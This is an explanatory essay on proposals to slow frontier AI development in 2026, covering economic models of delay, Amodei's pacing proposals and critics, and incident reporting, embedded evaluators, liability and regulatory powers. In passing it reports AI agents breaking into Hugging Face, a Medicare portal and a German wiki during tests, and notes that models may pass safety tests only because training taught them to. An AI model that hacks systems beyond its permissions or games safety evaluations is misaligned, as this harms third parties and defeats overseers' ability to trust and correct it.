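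Whether society can reverse a technology depends on law as well as engineering. A mandate gap like the one that protected leaded petrol can change the 0.43 in Gans's example to −0.38, even if everyone learns the truth.

A country can also learn from a technology's use elsewhere, as the FDA did when thalidomide injured children in Europe and Australia. Gans notes that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning overall. Each country has a reason to let others take the risk.

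Regulators have options between waiting and full release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms early enough to limit the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a controlled setting, then use any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that taxing the harm would not be enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

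A small trial exposes fewer people, but it has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI's trial of its flattering ChatGPT update did not.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Learning about many harms takes both use and time. Doctors could link smoking to lung cancer only after large numbers of people had smoked for decades. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model, and allows for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been widely used for long enough.

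In the model, a developer decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The developer knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator. It is also too eager to scale up, from society's point of view, because it captures too much of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that depends on the evidence so far. The regulator sets the caps by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

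Their first theorem is that no other policy in the model, including taxes, gives society a better guarantee in the worst case. The regulator does not need to know what the developer has privately learned or exactly how the developer's interests differ from society's. The worst case is a developer with no private information, because the regulator could then do no better than choose the path itself. A developer with private information may go slower than the limit. Since the developer is more eager than society to proceed, evidence that makes it slow down would generally worry society too.

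The second theorem deals with whether a regulator would stick to the policy. Developers may expect a regulator to give in later and plan accordingly. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace.

These are strong results about the form regulation should take, but they do not establish how strict it should be. If waiting yields very little information, the best limit may allow rapid growth. A policy with the best worst-case outcome may also do worse on average than another. The model assumes a single developer and perfect enforcement, with an infinite penalty for breaking the limit, so it cannot show what happens if a rival ignores the rules or a court strikes them down.

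The theorems also assume that people learn by waiting. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a dangerous technology become safe at some rate as people develop safeguards or pass laws, and they assume that making it safe gets no easier as the technology grows. Slowing down then gives people time to reduce the danger as well as to learn about it. But the rate is an input to the model, so the extension cannot explain why anyone would develop safeguards or pass laws.

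### When safety research determines the value of delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, focuses on how much that work achieves. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A society could not correct this harm afterwards, so delay helps only if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

Gan separates two sources of danger, following a distinction made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, counted per unit of capability gained. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both:

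monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Slower progress does not change the total step hazard, because developers still take the same steps, but it increases exposure to state hazard. If a model carries a hazard of 1% a month, keeping it at the frontier for twelve months instead of six raises the cumulative hazard from 0.06 to 0.12. Safety research in the extra months has to reduce risk enough to offset this increase. Gan proves that permanently reducing the share of computing power that goes to capability research makes catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. The same is true if the effect of safety research is small enough.

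Gan's numerical scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, one of the groups proposing to slow frontier AI. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Stricter safety rules would reduce that chance to about 40%. Gan treats these rules as a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power does not grow, and calculates that each month of safety research at the usual effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to produce that reduction.

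The 40% is therefore an assumption, and the productivity of safety research follows from it. If the full-speed risk stays at 75% but safety research is half as productive, Gan's formula gives a risk of about 57% after the same pause. If the research achieves nothing, the risk is about 76%, slightly higher than with no pause.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard, about 1.6% for each of three companies in the scenario, and a delay of no more than 12 months. No policy can keep both promises if the productivity of safety research is below 0.57 of its fitted value. At 0.69 or above, one policy can. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model doesn't establish whether any policy can. The policy that works devotes all computing power to safety research for a year, then repeats the original development path while putting the spare computing power into more safety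 research. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and would get no services for the first 30 months.

In the basic scenario, a pause does more good the earlier it comes, because the models are less dangerous and new knowledge can reduce more of the hazard still to come. By about month 16, a pause with the usual safety effort adds more risk than it removes. Waiting can make sense if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge becomes outdated. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a one-year pause is just after month 9.

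In one odd case, a pause helps even though safety research achieves nothing. If companies keep adding computing power during a one-year pause at the start, they can pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster, which lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. This result depends on the questionable assumption that very fast progress is no more dangerous per unit of capability gained than slow progress.

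In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan describes a case in which delay raises risk even though safety research works. This happens when the danger comes only from having models in the world, however capable they are, and safety knowledge builds up at the same rate however fast capabilities advance. Slower progress then only lengthens the time people are exposed to the danger.

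Gan calls the scenario's numbers "judgments, not estimates". Surveys of AI researchers report a median chance of catastrophe of only 5–10%, but lowering the full-speed risk does not change the productivity thresholds if the ceiling falls in proportion. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so nobody knows whether its productivity is above or below those thresholds. Gan concludes that measuring this productivity would make it easier to promise both safety and a limited delay.

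### Learning by waiting needs someone to measure

How quickly people learn over time is an assumption in all these models. In practice, it depends on whether someone keeps records, pays for studies and publishes the results.

Suppose a country delays a technology for ten years, and the technology has a 30% chance of being harmful, as in Gans's example. If a well-funded research programme has a 10% chance each year of discovering a harm if one exists, it has a 65% chance of discovering it within the ten years. If it finds nothing, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 13%. With a yearly chance of discovery of only 1%, the programme would probably miss a real harm, and finding nothing for ten years would lower the 30% only to 28%. If nobody is looking, the chance of harm stays at 30%, and the country has given up ten years of benefits without learning anything. Similarly, forty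 years of industry-funded research found no danger to the public from leaded petrol, but this was weak evidence that it was safe.

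## Proposals to slow frontier AI and their plans for the time gained

When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Dario Amodei thought they had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?", but by September 2026 he wanted extra time too. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon said they supported Amodei's proposal, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

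There are two main ways to use the time. Developers can do technical research to make their models safer. The rest of society can adapt, for instance by passing laws, repairing vulnerable computer systems or supporting people who lose their jobs. The 2026 proposals cover research in much more depth than adaptation, although laws, taxes and a treaty did much to correct the harms of leaded petrol, cigarettes and CFCs.

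### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, because they could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He says studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

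Amodei had two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

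He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment research. The claim depends on how productive that research would be, which nobody has measured. In Gan's model, this productivity largely determines whether delay helps.

### Five principles and a waiting period

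Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a possible American law. He published it in November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The law would rest on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of new frontier models and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
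4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole.

The government could block a company from releasing a model, or from training it or using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

The speed limit is the most concrete of these ideas. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would not stop the company from doing research with its older models or selling the new one.

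Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

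The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
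| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are highly uncertain. Those for the longer period are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The six-week delay to pretraining gains only two or three days in the group's model because other research continues during it. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

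On these figures, even the legal waiting period would gain less than half a year at its initial length, whereas Amodei hoped for one or two years. His other principles might add more. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary waiting period hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the capabilities he fears. Waiting fourteen days for each would add twelve weeks in total.

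A waiting period also does not require anyone to do safety research. A company could spend those weeks using its previous model to improve the next one.

### Is a year or two enough?

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He does not believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks are needed, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

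Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

Both men's plans depend on how long the United States can safely go slower. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a lead of a few months. That would make a modest slowdown less risky, but it gives less support to the slowdown of many years that Lifland wants.

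According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a treaty would work for only a limited time because computing power keeps growing even when everyone obeys the pause. As it grows, a country has less and less time to respond if a rival secretly resumes development. Amodei's more moderate aim may not be much easier to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need largely the same monitoring and verification to slow AI as to halt it.

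### When approval becomes a formality

Another proposal would require a company to present a safety case before deploying a model. If outside auditors found the case unconvincing, the company would have to stop development until it had answered their concerns. Westover (2026), also writing for the AI Futures Project, objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under great pressure to let companies continue. Westover argues that companies would probably carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

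Putting the burden of proof on the company is an attractive idea, but it may achieve little if auditors cannot say what evidence would be good enough. Frances Kelsey, by contrast, could name the missing evidence when she held up thalidomide's approval.

Westover would start with rules that require less judgement, such as a six-month ban on using new models for AI research or a cap on the computing power used for it. Companies would use the time to secure their systems and work on alignment, while researchers developed a science of risk assessment and governments sought an international ban. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

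### How restraint can backfire

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that people in these debates often conflate. Safety progress is the ability to develop new capabilities safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

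Restraint gives researchers more time for safety work, but they still have to make progress for the delay to be worthwhile. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year and puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year of delay does more good than harm only if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now and to humanity's future. He thinks safety research could quite easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. If nobody made any progress, the delay would do more harm than good on this calculation.

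Better algorithms limit how long restraint could last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A pause would probably slow this progress, with fewer researchers and experiments. Carlsmith thinks controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years, which is longer than Amodei asked for but may be too short for Lifland.

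Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI models without building any. Rival countries have no neutral body that they trust with their technical secrets, so they might combine development into a single project or let one dominant country enforce the rules. Restraint could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Progress might build up during a pause and then reach society all at once, leaving people less time to adapt than they would have under steady development.

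Despite these dangers, Carlsmith supports serious efforts to make restraint possible. He is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation. He also rejects the view that campaigners should give up technical safety research to concentrate on a ban.

### No agreed meaning, and little trust

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht argues that the main problem with pacing AI development is that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. He distinguishes between input limits, which restrict the resources spent on development; safety gates, which a model must pass before development continues; and speed limits, which allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. He thinks a lasting system would use them in sequence, but that practical problems make most versions almost unworkable today. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure, but companies could game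 them fairly easily. If nobody works out a better design, he expects frightened politicians to do something crude, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, is more concerned with who sets the pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they hindered it. He points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) also allows that the calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that extra time would be strategically useful to the leading companies.

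Karpf was responding to the September essay. The November essay addresses part of his objection by calling for legal requirements, though Anthropic's 14-day wait remains voluntary. Voluntary limits can also make binding ones less likely, as the recommended limit on lead in petrol did in 1926.

### The case for learning from use

Pacing could also delay the discovery of harm. The best argument for this view is Joshua Gans's, which favors faster adoption when harms can be discovered only through use. It predates the 2026 proposals.

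Amodei's account of 2023 partly supports this argument. If a pause then would have been wasted because the models were too weak to study, someone could say the same in 2028 about a pause in 2026. But Amodei thinks current models already misbehave in ways worth studying, and that more capable ones could do catastrophic damage. Gans's argument is weakest where harm is hard to reverse. Wider public use is also not the only way to learn, since much of the recent evidence about misbehaving agents came from companies' own training and tests.

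Some forms of pacing would interfere with learning from use much more than others. Under Amodei's waiting period, customers could use a new model while the company waited to use it for research. A safety gate that blocked the model's release would prevent that learning. Westover, who wants much slower development, warns that blocking release could also leave people less aware of what the best models can do. Leicht describes another option, in which companies would move computing power from research to products, so capabilities would advance more slowly while people used AI more. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks have both suggested versions of this.

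### Who would help society adapt

Technical research may get more attention partly because it is easier to accumulate. A reader commenting on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that technical progress tends to build up over any length of time, while institution-building does not. The history of tobacco regulation fits this argument, since evidence about smoking grew for decades while Congress repeatedly excluded tobacco from new safety laws.

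Amodei writes in his September essay that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation. But his three steps are to put evaluators inside companies, coordinate within democracies and seek agreement with authoritarian governments. None of them gives the public a forum or the power to decide.

Anthropic had made more specific proposals for adaptation in June, three months before that essay. In its framework for advanced AI, it called on governments, industry and civil society to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. It also proposed wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Governments can already tax and spend for these purposes, but slower AI development would not by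 itself make them do so.

Under the November essay's proposals, states and courts would keep some power to act for the rest of society. Amodei writes that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that companies that follow the law should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with them. These powers matter because state lawsuits helped raise cigarette prices and led Meta to accept limits on teenagers' use of its platforms.

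The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposals specify how to override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies. Policymakers would have to build much of what the system needs to work.

Leicht gives adaptation a larger role than Amodei does. He wants slower progress so that cyberdefenders can recover from one powerful model before a freely available equivalent appears, and so that legislators can pass a law in the time it takes to develop a new generation of models. He thinks slower progress could also reduce the need for strict safety rules. That would depend on defenders and legislators using the extra time, and legislators often failed to do so in the earlier cases.

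In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast frontier AI develops. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. It would have a better claim than Amodei to speak for the people affected, but it would still need governments to make companies obey.

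## What correcting AI harms would need besides time

A citizens' assembly could decide how fast AI should develop, but it could not correct harms that nobody had measured or that no public body had the power to stop. Correction requires measurement, incentives and authority. Commercial aviation comes closer than most industries to having all three, though its regulators have sometimes acted too late.

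### How aviation finds its faults

American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has run the system since 1976 and cannot punish the people who report, removes names and publishes the reports in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days, so people have a reason to report.

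The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules. It is independent of the FAA and can criticise regulators as well as manufacturers. Lawyers may not use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its findings.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of this system. On 29 October 2018, one crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the design would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year life.

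The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The estimate of fifteen crashes in 45 years works out to one every three years, so a few more months may have seemed a tolerable risk. But the estimate assumed that nearly all crews would handle the fault correctly. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March, although it had had evidence, legal power and an estimate of the danger within weeks of the first crash.

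### Incident reports

AI has only the beginnings of a reporting system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury and harm from a "catastrophic risk". An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

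That threshold excluded the most serious known case. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not have to be reported. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably have fallen below the threshold too, since it injured nobody. Aviation, by contrast, treats a near miss as valuable evidence because it reveals a fault before anyone dies.

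The hack did create pressure for change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state set out its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

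The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file. CalMatters (2025) explains that people cannot get them through public records requests, and that even the copies shared with legislators may omit anything companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes as anonymised and aggregated. Withholding names makes sense, as it does in aviation, but an aggregated summary is much less useful to outside researchers than the individual reports NASA publishes.

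Employees might fill some of the gaps, since unnamed OpenAI staff said they had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki. But Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers the law protects for reporting a danger.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require reporting. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report and is due to take effect in January 2027. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI waited 29 days to warn Australia after recording the Medicare breach.

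Public databases cover a wider range of harms. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone and relies heavily on news stories. It therefore misses whatever companies keep to themselves, and its totals rise when journalists pay more attention to AI. A list of incidents also can't include a harm that has no date, such as a gradual increase in loneliness. Detecting that kind of harm requires measuring the same thing in the same way for years. British scientists discovered the ozone hole because they had been measuring ozone this way since the 1950s, before anyone suspected CFCs.

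### Evaluators inside the companies

Incident reports cover only what a company has noticed. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, desks in its offices and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

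METR soon ran into this limit. In November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable aim for a company that wants to slow the race, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

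Redactions mattered less in earlier reviews, when evaluators had access to less information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers its pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, with some stated exceptions. Under older terms, Anthropic could also have blocked METR's review of part of its August risk report, but the company made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). However, that review relied only on Anthropic's own report.

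OpenAI's terms are tighter. Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions.

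Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but the public would not.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly how such limits affect its work. By 4 December it had used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI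 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. She worries that discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science, and that standards cannot develop while outsiders must rely on judgements they cannot inspect.

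Evaluators' pay and funding also matter. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Neither precaution stops an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company they assess. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

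Public funding would be the most useful of these, as the forty years of industry-funded research on leaded petrol suggest. But it would not be enough without a legal right of entry, because a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily.

### Who pays for the harm

A company usually fixes a fault quickly when the fault hurts the company itself. In July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt an internal service that agents had knocked offline. The staff then resumed the hacking tests, and the later damage fell mainly on Hugging Face. Similarly, a company loses customers when its chatbot crashes, but it may gain a loyal customer when a lonely man becomes dependent on the chatbot.

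Liability law can shift some of these costs back to the company that caused them. Courts have begun to apply it to AI, but with mixed results:

- In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
- In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation suit over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the chatbot could be wrong, and to the fact that the one journalist who read the claim did not believe it.
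- The same month, the federal judge in the Character.AI case let the family of Sewell Setzer III treat the app as a product, so far as their claims concerned its design.

Product liability could be powerful, because a family has to show that the design was defective rather than that the company meant harm. They still have to prove that the defect caused the injury. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026, makes both easier to prove. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, so it would not help someone who had lost a job or a skill.

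Insurance could make companies pay for risk before anyone is hurt, because an insurer can charge careless developers more. But some insurers currently prefer not to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Refusing cover warns of a harm but does not correct it by itself. Insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, but Britain did not ban asbestos until 1999.

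Fines have to be large enough for companies to notice. Under SB 53, California can seek at most $1 million per violation. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine costs even the smallest of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators gave up liability provisions after industry lobbying, which left California's law weaker than its supporters had wanted.

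Enforcement matters as much as the maximum penalty. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, saying its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face break-in (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Lawsuits by American states did a lot to change the tobacco companies' behaviour, but only after decades.

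A company that spends more than its rivals on safety is usually at a competitive disadvantage, but Amodei argues that competition can also encourage safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practices. Embedded evaluators are a fair test of this idea. OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks, but with a weaker version. Rivals have more reason to copy the part that recruits and journalists can see than the expensive details.

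### Who has the power to act

The European Commission has the clearest authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict or withdraw them from the European market and fine their makers. It can do so before anyone has died. But the AI Act exempts research, which leaves the Commission's power over internal tests uncertain, and most of the agent incidents began in those tests.

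The US government has acted faster, but with less basis in law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

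These powers are strong, but Congress designed export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, not to judge whether a product is safe. The FDA had a similar problem when it tried to regulate cigarettes under a law written for medicines. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was also refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, companies cannot prepare for the standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it fairly.

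The Federal Trade Commission has a more familiar power, over unfair and deceptive business practices. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. These demands may reveal a great deal, as lawsuits did with tobacco. But the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the law it is using. To show that a practice is unfair, it must also find that the practice substantially injures consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. That test fits harm to a misled customer better than harm to a website whose operators never dealt with OpenAI.

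States have filled some of the gap, and the federal government has tried to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel them. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but a weak one can block stronger rules, as the cigarette labelling law of 1965 did. SB 53 has a neater arrangement, in which California can accept reports made under a federal standard it judges good enough, so a company need not report everything twice.

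Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, and Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on recursive self-improvement. New laws would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Congress can hold hearings without either, and hearings can make a difference. For example, Senator Muskie's hearings in 1966 helped end the assumption that low levels of lead were harmless.

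### The slow loss of professional skill

Most of these powers concern accidents, deception or injury. Other possible harms have no obvious regulator. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Economists dispute how much of this AI caused, but even if they agreed, no agency could slow such a change. No one is responsible for public knowledge either. In 2025 the foundation that runs Wikipedia said human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, partly because AI tools and search engines now answer questions directly. With fewer readers, Wikipedia may eventually have fewer volunteers to write the articles those answers rely on.

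Loss of skill is easier to study. A doctor who relies on software to spot a disease may become worse at spotting it herself. That may not matter if the software always works. But a person who has lost the skill cannot check the software, so any plan that relies on human approval of AI decisions would also work less well.

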